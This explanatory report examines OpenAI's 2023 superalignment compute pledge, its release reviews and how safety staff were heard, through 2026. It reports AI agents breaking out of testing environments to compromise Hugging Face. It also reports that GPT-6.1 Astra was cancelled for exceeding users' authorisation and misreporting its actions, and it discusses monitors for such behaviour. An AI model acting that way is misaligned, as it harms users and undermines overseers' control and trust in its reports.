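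Suppose the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year. On the most generous reading, the company owes a fifth of that each year, or 80 units over four years. On the second reading, it owes a fifth of a single year's supply, spread evenly over the four years, which is 5 units a year and 20 in total. On the third reading, it also owes 20 units in total but can deliver most of them late, for example 1, 2, 2 and 15 units in successive years.

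If the company's running compute in the first year was also 100 units, the New Yorker's figure comes to between 1 and 2 units a year. The team lasted about ten months, so the last column shows ten-twelfths of the first year's amount.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due in the first ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's supply | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
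| A fifth of one year's supply, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| A fifth of one year's supply, mostly at the end | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 0.8 |
| What the team reportedly received | 1 to 2 | none, team dissolved | none | none | | 0.8 to 1.7 |

By May 2024, the team had received between 5% and 10% of what OpenAI owed it on the most generous reading of the promise, and between 20% and 40% on the even 5-unit reading. The team was on track or slightly ahead only on the back-loaded schedule.

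Probably few of the people who joined in 2023 understood the promise as back-loaded. But this reading is hard to rule out from the text alone, and Leike's plan makes it somewhat plausible because it needed huge amounts of compute near the end. The behaviour of the people involved counts against it. If OpenAI had been following a back-loaded schedule, McGrew or Murati could have told Leike that his chips were coming in 2026. Murati reportedly told him instead that the commitment was unrealistic, which she would have had little reason to say if it were on schedule.

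It is also very hard to catch a company breaking a back-loaded promise. In the example, OpenAI could give 1, 2 and 2 units in the first three years and still claim to be on schedule, although it would have delivered only a quarter of the total. A shortfall would become clear only in the fourth year, when the other 15 were due. By dissolving the team after ten months, OpenAI removed the people who would have known if those units did not arrive.

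### How growth changes the percentages

OpenAI's compute has grown since July 2023. Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote in January 2026 that the company had committed nearly $1.4 trillion over the next eight years to expanding its computing capacity. With each new data centre, the 2023 compute on which the 20% promise was based becomes a smaller share of the total.

Suppose that by the fourth year OpenAI runs 1,000 units of compute a year, ten times the original 100. The 20 units it owes that year on the most generous reading are then 2% of its compute. The 15 units at the end of the back-loaded schedule are 1.5%, and the 5 units under the even schedule are 0.5%. OpenAI could even have given the team almost nothing for three years and then delivered all 80 units of the most generous total in the fourth, using 8% of that year's compute. Many readers in 2023 thought OpenAI had promised a fifth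 of all its compute, which would be 200 units that year.

A percentage alone is therefore not much use for judging whether OpenAI kept its pledge. If OpenAI announced in 2027 that 2% of its compute went to superintelligence alignment, that could be exactly what it promised or a tenth of it, depending on which total the promised 20% refers to.

The New Yorker's range has the same problem, because it is a share of the company's compute, not of the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI was already running 250 units a year while the team existed, 2% would be 5 units, enough to satisfy the even reading. At 1%, the company would have needed to run 500 units a year to reach the same amount. There is also an error in the other direction, because the secured compute included orders and some of those chips had presumably not arrived. If only 60 of the 100 units were running in the first year, 1%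 to 2% would be 0.6 to 1.2 units.

The most generous reading is still implausible. For 2% of the company's compute to equal 20 units, OpenAI would have had to be running, within ten months, ten times the compute it had secured by July 2023, and all of Kahn's sources said that the team received nothing close to 20% of that secured compute. OpenAI probably also fell short of 5 units a year, but this conclusion rests on assumptions about growth that only the company could confirm.

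It is also unclear whether alignment researchers had more compute than before the pledge. Leike told Wiblin that the pledge was a lot more than three times what OpenAI had been investing in alignment. If he was thinking of 20 units a year, the earlier level was well below 7. The 1 to 2 units that the team reportedly received could have been either an increase or a cut.

### What the team published, and how it ended

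With the compute it had, the team did publish experiments in December 2023 on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a less capable AI model supervises a more capable one. The experiments address a basic difficulty with aligning very intelligent systems, which is that people may have to supervise them without being able to fully check their work. Developers currently train models such as ChatGPT partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

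Nobody can run that experiment directly yet, so the team used a weak model in place of the human. Leike had described an early form of the approach to Filan that summer, when Collin Burns was leading it. The researchers divided a dataset into easy questions, which a small model could answer correctly, and hard ones, which it could not. They then looked for ways to make a large model do well on the whole set. If a model can correctly apply what it learns from supervision on easy problems to hard ones, people might be able to supervise an AI system on the work they understand and have some reason to trust the rest. The danger is that the large model learns to produce answers that merely look right to its supervisor.

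Kahn describes the December experiments as successful, but one of his sources said that the lack of compute had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. The source does not seem to have said what those ideas were, so outsiders cannot judge what the shortage prevented. The automated researcher was the most ambitious idea the team had made public, and it needed by far the most compute. It might have failed with any amount of compute, as Leike had acknowledged. He told Filan that the team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on useful alignment research and found that it was "just not smart enough".

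OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three of the four years remaining. Leike had said in 2023 that if OpenAI missed the goal of solving the problem in that time, "we have to tell the public". He had no similar arrangement for reporting a shortfall in compute, and with the team gone, the company no longer had anyone whose main job was to ask for the compute.

OpenAI's research direction also changed. Kahn reads Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike as a plan to put much more effort into testing the models OpenAI was developing and less into theoretical work on future ones. That choice is defensible, but OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and moving away from that subject made it less likely to spend the full amount there.

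### The answer to the senators

Five US senators wrote to OpenAI two months later, on 22 July 2024. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that in July 2023 OpenAI had committed at least 20% of "the computing resources we had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period". He wrote that the commitment had always been meant for safety work across the company and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. He gave no figure for the compute used so far. He was not strictly required to, because he had answered yes and the senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no.

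Kwon's version of the promise is easier to keep than the original. It replaces the "next four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date, and "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", which covers much more.

He had a point about the team, since the second version of the 2023 pledge did mention many teams and Leike had told Wiblin much the same. But in the 2023 post, OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce risks like misuse and bias. It promised the 20% for the new problem, superintelligence alignment. It is hard to see how that promise had "always" been a commitment to safety efforts in general.

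The change could greatly affect whether OpenAI meets its pledge. Leike told Filan that the day-to-day work of aligning OpenAI's products, which his old team had once shared, had grown to involve probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. He also said that the main technique, training models on human feedback, had made them much more valuable commercially. Suppose that this work uses 19 units of compute a year and superintelligence alignment uses 1. If OpenAI counts both as safety, it meets even the most generous reading of its pledge without giving Leike's former colleagues any more compute.

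Altman loosened the wording in another way. In a post that NDTV (2024) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", leaving out the words "we had secured". Taken literally, this is a promise of a fifth of all the company's compute, which would be 200 units a year instead of 20 in the example with ten-fold growth. He probably did not mean to make a new promise, since he began the sentence with "as we said last july". But anyone who read only his post would have inferred a much larger commitment than Kwon had confirmed to the senators.

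### Is anyone keeping count?

OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledge since then. The closest figure, from August 2026, is also 20% and is easy to confuse with the pledge. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's most capable models for signs of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to steal data or get past safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity being monitored.

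This differs from the 2023 promise because it is a share of only the "inference" compute being monitored, which models use to produce answers or carry out tasks. The company also uses chips for many other things. If the monitored activity took up 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would use 6 units. The monitoring also protects against models that OpenAI already has, and the post does not mention the 2023 promise. OpenAI could still count the monitoring toward that promise under Kwon's broad definition.

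The post has better news for alignment researchers than the percentage. OpenAI had paused many research projects until it could move them to more secure computers, and it was moving the safety and alignment projects first. The Superalignment team had reported the opposite, that it asked for chips and waited while others used them. OpenAI's decision favoured safety staff when compute was scarce, although priority during an emergency is not the same as a guaranteed share.

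The four years end on 5 July 2027. By then OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and how much it has used for other safety work. It could give the last two as percentages of the first to keep the absolute amounts secret from competitors.

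## Could safety staff stop or delay a release?

Some safety staff tested models that already had a launch date, and their findings mattered only if someone was willing to change that date. Most of the accounts from 2022 to 2025 describe reviews that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft skipped, rushed or narrowed. But in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in alignment tests.

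### The Deployment Safety Board and its successors

OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Little is public about who sat on it or what was supposed to happen if it objected.

The joint board seems to have approved releases rather than only advising on them, though this could delay a release only if people waited for its approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, reports that in winter 2022 he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman would have had little reason to mention the approvals if they didn't matter.

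Safety staff could advise on a release but not veto it under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, which already gave the Safety Advisory Group the advisory role it has today. The Edge Singapore reported that the group would base its advice on a monthly report from Aleksander Madry's preparedness team. The veto belonged to the directors, who could hold a model back even if the leadership had deemed it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

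For a few months in 2024, the executives in charge of alignment science, preparedness, safety systems and security at OpenAI (IT Brew, *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, 2024) sat with Altman and three other directors on the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

In September, OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the heads of the safety teams that ran the tests lost their seats, as did Altman. Fortune (2024) lists four directors as members: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

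### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model through its search engine, Bing, on people in India who did not know what they were talking to. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the New Yorker's investigation, the test bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, and Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied the story and later admitted it.

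Kokotajlo had told a version of this story to the New York Times in June 2024. He said he had heard that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely. His account was secondhand, so the board's response is less well established than the test, which Microsoft admitted.

OpenAI also failed to slow the wider launch, in which Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing. It had urged Microsoft to move slowly because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

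If these reports are right, OpenAI's staff had less trouble persuading their own company than OpenAI had persuading Microsoft. In the earlier example, this would be like another firm launching its own copy of the model before Priya, the tester, had signed the launch form. OpenAI still bears some responsibility, because it had given Microsoft the model and Microsoft could ignore their shared review process. Altman also failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

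### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified about the India release on 7 May 2026. Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in Musk v. OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

Campbell testified that the model posed little risk to people in India, but that OpenAI needed to set a strong precedent so that people would reliably follow its safety processes when the technology became more powerful. If a company skips a review and nothing bad happens, its managers may conclude that they can skip the next one, and they may not know which model is the first to need a review.

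It is sensible to review a weak model less than a strong one, and a company that wants to do so can write a shorter review for weak models into its rules. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, made a similar argument about another model on the same day. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was answering a hypothetical question, his testimony is not evidence that the allegation was true.

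Campbell also said she had joined OpenAI because of its mission to benefit humanity and had seen its focus shift from research toward commercial products. She worried that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. The company offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, although The Mendocino Voice dates that to the end of the year as well.

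Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell acknowledged that developing commercial AI products requires a great deal of computing power, but added that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman took the opposite view in his testimony the following week, arguing that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports.

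She also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. Her answer was awkward for Musk, who had presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. The comparison has little bearing on the India release, since a company can be more careful than a competitor and still fail to follow its own procedure.

The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether Campbell was right about how OpenAI reviewed its models, because the jury was deciding Musk's claims about the charity and could reject them even if it believed everything Campbell said. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

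### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in the week Leike resigned, was an early test of the Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet it, according to a report the Sun Journal carried that summer. OpenAI invited its employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the tests took one week.

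OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule was squeezed and said the company was rethinking its approach.

Both accounts may be accurate. A hurried test can still give the right answer, and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the model a "medium" risk, a level at which the framework allowed release. The party invitation is more revealing than the length of the tests, because it suggests that the leaders expected a pass and had made no plans for a failure. If a tester had found something alarming on the Thursday, the company would have had almost no time to repeat the experiment, let alone build a safeguard, and the person asking for a delay would have had to spoil an event to which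 the whole company was invited.

The three sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. They do not seem to have claimed that anyone on the safety team asked to postpone the release and was refused. The episode is therefore good evidence that the testers were under pressure, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if they had said no.

### Steven Adler and the promised tests

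Steven Adler, who worked on testing for dangerous abilities at OpenAI until late 2024, argued in an April 2025 essay that the company was not running a kind of test it had promised.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework said that the company would consider the worst known case, including a version of a model that someone had deliberately trained to do harm. To find out how capable such a version would be, testers have to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow subject. For example, a model might correctly answer 30% of a set of difficult virology questions before fine-tuning on virology and 60% after. A company that tests only the original model could badly underestimate what a determined group could do with it.

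Adler found that OpenAI had reported limited results of this kind for GPT-4o and none for its newer, stronger models, o1 and o3-mini. He told the Financial Times it was great that OpenAI had set such a high bar, but that the public deserved to know if the company was not following through. The newspaper also reported that some testers now had days to examine a new model, compared with months for GPT-4.

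OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests, that its methods were the best it could do, and that it described them openly in its reports. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI had also automated some of its tests, which is a fair reason for them to take less time but does not explain why a type of test was missing.

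Within days OpenAI published its 2025 framework. Adler pointed out that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions for most models, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. A tester can delay a launch by citing a required test only until the company drops the requirement, so testing commitments may be of little use to the staff who rely on them.

OpenAI did run such tests later that year on a model that it planned to let outsiders download and fine-tune. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. Before the launch in August, researchers trained versions of the model for biological and cyber tasks and measured how dangerous they became. So safety testing could delay a release by a few weeks, at least for a model that OpenAI could not take back after release. It isn't clear whether safety staff asked for the delay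 or Altman decided on it himself.

### David Robinson and the launch reports

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). These reports, also called system cards, describe how OpenAI tested a model, what it found and which safeguards it added. Robinson resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

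He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which the company calls "iterative deployment". It releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objections that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable.

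The first part of his argument is nearly true by definition, since a company can only learn from an error after making one. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are. If a chatbot gives a rude answer, the company can apologise and retrain it. But it cannot undo the damage if a group of AI agents shuts down a hospital's computers, one of the dangers Robinson asks readers to imagine.

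Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of backup so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." The comparison is limited because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail, partly from studying past accidents, while AI developers are often surprised by what a new model does. Robinson seems to accept this, because he also calls for a new science of keeping dangerous AI agents under control.

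OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson had already argued that new rules would not be enough, because he thought the culture was at fault. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and did not blame them, but he thought they could not take enough care while the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

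The quoted passages do not mention him trying to stop a launch, and his job probably gave him little formal power to do so. Someone who writes a safety report describes a decision that other people make. Still, the report can affect a launch before anyone outside the company reads it. Suppose a draft states that testers finished only 60 of 100 planned trials. The head of product may prefer to wait two days for the other 40 rather than publish that sentence, in which case the writer has delayed the launch without having any authority over it.

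This works only if the company has to publish the report by launch day, and OpenAI has often published late or not at all. Its report on GPT-4o came out nearly three months after the model. In April 2025 it launched GPT-4.1 without a report, saying the model was not at the frontier. A California law that took effect in January 2026 now requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report no later than the launch. The law gives the report's author a firmer deadline to use, but it does not require the results to be good.

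Robinson's main example also shows the limits of any review before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were still in testing, so even a perfect launch review would have come too late. Employees had warned in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

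### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, from October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it did only what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that fails both is particularly hard to supervise. For example, if it opens a user's email when asked only to tidy a folder, and then leaves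 this out of its summary, the user may never find out.

This is the clearest case at OpenAI of safety tests stopping a major launch. It nearly meets the strict definition of realised influence, because without the tests the company would have had no apparent reason to cancel. Jain's own power is less clear. She may have stopped the launch herself, or she may have persuaded OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the company's published rules.

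OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers already had new models to use. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, only the week before. Businesses would also not want an agent that exceeded its instructions and hid the fact, so the product team had its own reasons to be unhappy with the results. Safety staff would find it harder to stop the release of a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only in the hands of a few. Still, OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help, a valuable improvement to give up in a race with other companies.

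### What had changed since 2024?

New rules probably explain only part of the decision. Neither of the evaluations that Jain cited measures any of the three dangerous abilities in the 2025 framework. OpenAI had been rewriting the framework since August, so staff may have been applying a newer standard, but an incident had prompted the rewrite.

The Hugging Face breach seems the most likely cause. It made the danger of agents exceeding their instructions concrete, and GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in a test of that tendency. The order of events supports this. Before the breach, employees had warned by email about poor monitoring and, according to Business Standard, the company ignored them. Afterwards, it stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, as The News International reports.

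If so, the cancellation partly supports Robinson's criticism. OpenAI became more careful because a failure had shown it what to look for, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. This does not show that the company would be as careful about a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

Outside pressure made the breach harder to ignore. By 10 September the US Senate was investigating OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Altman had also publicly backed a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down. After that, it would have been hard for him to launch a model that his own head of safety considered worse than the last one. The breach caused much of this pressure, so their effects are hard to separate.

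The people in charge had changed too. Jain was leading safety after Heidecke left, and on 9 September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* suspects his appointment was a public relations move, since it came amid the uproar over the breach and OpenAI's agreement with California required it to add a director like him by late October. He had been on the board for less than three weeks when OpenAI cancelled the launch, and there is no sign he took part in the decision. Jain's role is clearer, but Heidecke might have made the same recommendation with the same test results.

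OpenAI has since made it somewhat easier for outsiders to learn how it makes such decisions. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. The assessments came too late to explain the September decision, but the assessors could report whether OpenAI listens to its safety staff the next time a launch date is at stake.

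## Could they publish their findings and have objections heard?

Safety staff who cannot stop a launch can still publish their findings or raise objections directly with the company's leaders. Several people who worked at OpenAI say both became harder between 2023 and 2026. The company responds that it has good reasons to be careful about what its staff publish and to protect its secrets.

### Miles Brundage and the limits on publishing

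Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI Readiness, left in October 2024 after more than six years at the company and explained why in a Substack essay. Fortune (2024) summarised his first reason as a complaint that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

Brundage wrote, more gently, that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some publishing limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but by 2024 they had become too much for him.

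A company can limit research in this way without banning a paper. Suppose a researcher drafts an estimate of how many office jobs the next model could do. While the company is small, one manager reads the draft and it goes out in a week, but once the company is famous, lawyers, communications staff and lobbyists each ask for changes, and a weaker version comes out four months later. Brundage did not name a paper that OpenAI had stopped, so his essay is better evidence of a slow and tiring process than of suppressed findings.

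His second reason was independence, because he found it hard to be impartial about a company while working there. He also thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them. He wanted to warn people that AI's dangers were urgent, but such warnings are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". OpenAI could not have solved this problem by relaxing its reviews, because readers would still have known that he worked there.

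Independence also matters when an adviser disagrees with the chief executive. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that Brundage, unlike Altman, argued for cooperation with China on AI safety. He warned that treating AI as a contest only one country can win makes companies more likely to cut corners.

Brundage's third reason was that he wanted to work on questions that affect the whole industry, and he thought some of that research would have more effect if he did it outside OpenAI. This is hardly a complaint about the company, and he wrote that he had done much of what he came to do.

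In the most widely repeated line of his essay, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also distinguished being ready now from being on course to be ready in time.

He criticised OpenAI more sharply in March 2025, after it published a document about its approach to safety. The document cited GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of an older approach. OpenAI had released the model in stages over about nine months for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The company now described this as outsized caution relative to the model's apparent power, and linked it to an earlier belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump.

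Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied on X that OpenAI was rewriting its own history. He wrote that the staged release had nothing to do with a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was entirely consistent with the "iterative deployment" it now recommended. He accepted that releasing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but said nobody could have known that in 2019.

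Brundage worried mainly about the lesson OpenAI would draw for future models. If the company later treats an uneventful release as proof that the caution was excessive, anyone who wants to delay the next one will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which safety staff rarely have before a launch. He could make this argument in public within days because he no longer needed anyone's approval to publish it.

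### Research on AGI risks and on jobs

Two months before Brundage left, Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Such an effect is difficult to document because people who expect trouble stop trying to publish, which leaves no record of rejected papers.

Kokotajlo connected the difficulty of publishing to communications and lobbying staff gaining more say over what was published. Brundage blamed OpenAI's prominence and the number of reviews. They may have been describing the same reviewers, whom Kokotajlo trusted less than Brundage did. Neither gives the date and outcome of a particular paper's review, so an outsider can't judge from these accounts whether the reviewers were unreasonable.

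A similar dispute arose over economic research. The economic research team had been part of Brundage's AGI Readiness group until 2024, when OpenAI moved it under a new chief economist. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, left in 2025 and complained in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was moving away from real research and "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Windows Central, citing a WIRED report, adds that at least two researchers had left over the company's reluctance to publish work that showed AI in a bad light, including work on its economic effects.

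Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded with an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was not only a research institution but also the company putting AI into the world, so it should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a respectable ambition but a poor rule for deciding what to publish. If economists at OpenAI found that AI would eliminate a third of call-centre jobs within two years, a government would want to know at once, even if nobody at the company had a remedy.

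In September 2025, under the new arrangement, the team published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a large study that Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig helped write. A company can more easily approve a study of how people use a popular product than a forecast of unemployment, so its publication does not refute Cunningham's charge. His charge would be much stronger if he or WIRED's other sources had identified a finding that OpenAI withheld. He wanted the team to follow its results wherever they led. Executives had the final say, and there was no sign that they had changed their approach when he left.

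### When executives listen and carry on

An objection is heard if someone who could change the decision takes it seriously enough to answer, and heeded if the decision then changes. Companies tend to offer a hearing. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees asked for protection for people who warn the public about AI. OpenAI responded that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

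A hotline can only pass on warnings, and the committee could still only advise. Few people in between could act on an objection either. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Madry, before OpenAI reassigned him, was at one point the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the formal rules, which let safety staff advise but left decisions to executives.

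In the clearest example of executives hearing an objection but not heeding it, two employees warned them about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. The executives defended the quick pace of testing, because they wanted to keep to the release schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats, which cites a New York Times report of this exchange.

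The two employees therefore got a reason, which Saunders says he did not get for most of his proposals. But the reason was about the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. An executive who thought the danger was remote might have made the same choice in good faith. It is harder to excuse the company for later not mentioning the warnings on 31 August, when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the Democrats' letter.

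After the breach, OpenAI built new monitors. In late October it reported that when it replayed the breach with these monitors running, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers knew roughly what to look for in hindsight, but the result still suggests that the two employees had asked for something feasible and useful. OpenAI seems to have improved its monitoring because of the breach, after the employees' warning had failed to persuade it.

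### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a major security incident, he went above the executives and shared the memo with the board.

thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, summarises Aschenbrenner's account of the response. The human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, and told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. Thezvi calls this description of the memo "totally absurd". A company could reasonably object to a researcher who spread alarming claims about one nationality of colleagues, but worrying that a government might steal valuable technology is an ordinary part of security work.

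OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company's reason was alleged leaking, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. OpenAI also fired Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, on the same grounds. It was not clear what either man had allegedly leaked.

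On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said such exchanges were normal at OpenAI. He also said that, when the company fired him, someone told him the memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning". OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

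If Aschenbrenner remembers the remark correctly, OpenAI punished him for the document, but more heavily because of the memo, so its stated reason would be true but incomplete. Thezvi goes further and concludes that, if the account is accurate, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in retaliation for blowing the whistle. Both conclusions depend on Aschenbrenner's account, and he is the only public source for what he was told.

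Company politics may also have mattered. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. Before Aschenbrenner was dismissed, interviewers asked about his activity during that crisis and about the Superalignment team's "loyalty" to the company. Those questions would be strange if the inquiry were only about a leaked document.

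Aschenbrenner's memo asking for better protection against theft reached the directors, but it is unclear whether they acted on it. Saunders later told the Senate that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models, which suggests that Aschenbrenner was right about at least part of the problem. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board. The appointment shows that the company cared about security by then, but nothing connects it to the memo.

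The warning did more damage than the uncertainty about what happened to the memo. A board can oversee a company only if people tell it about problems that executives would prefer to handle themselves. If OpenAI punished an employee for informing its directors, other employees had reason to doubt the board-led committee that OpenAI recommended to them two months after firing him.

### The dismissals of October 2026

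On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit it. Wang was a programme manager who helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

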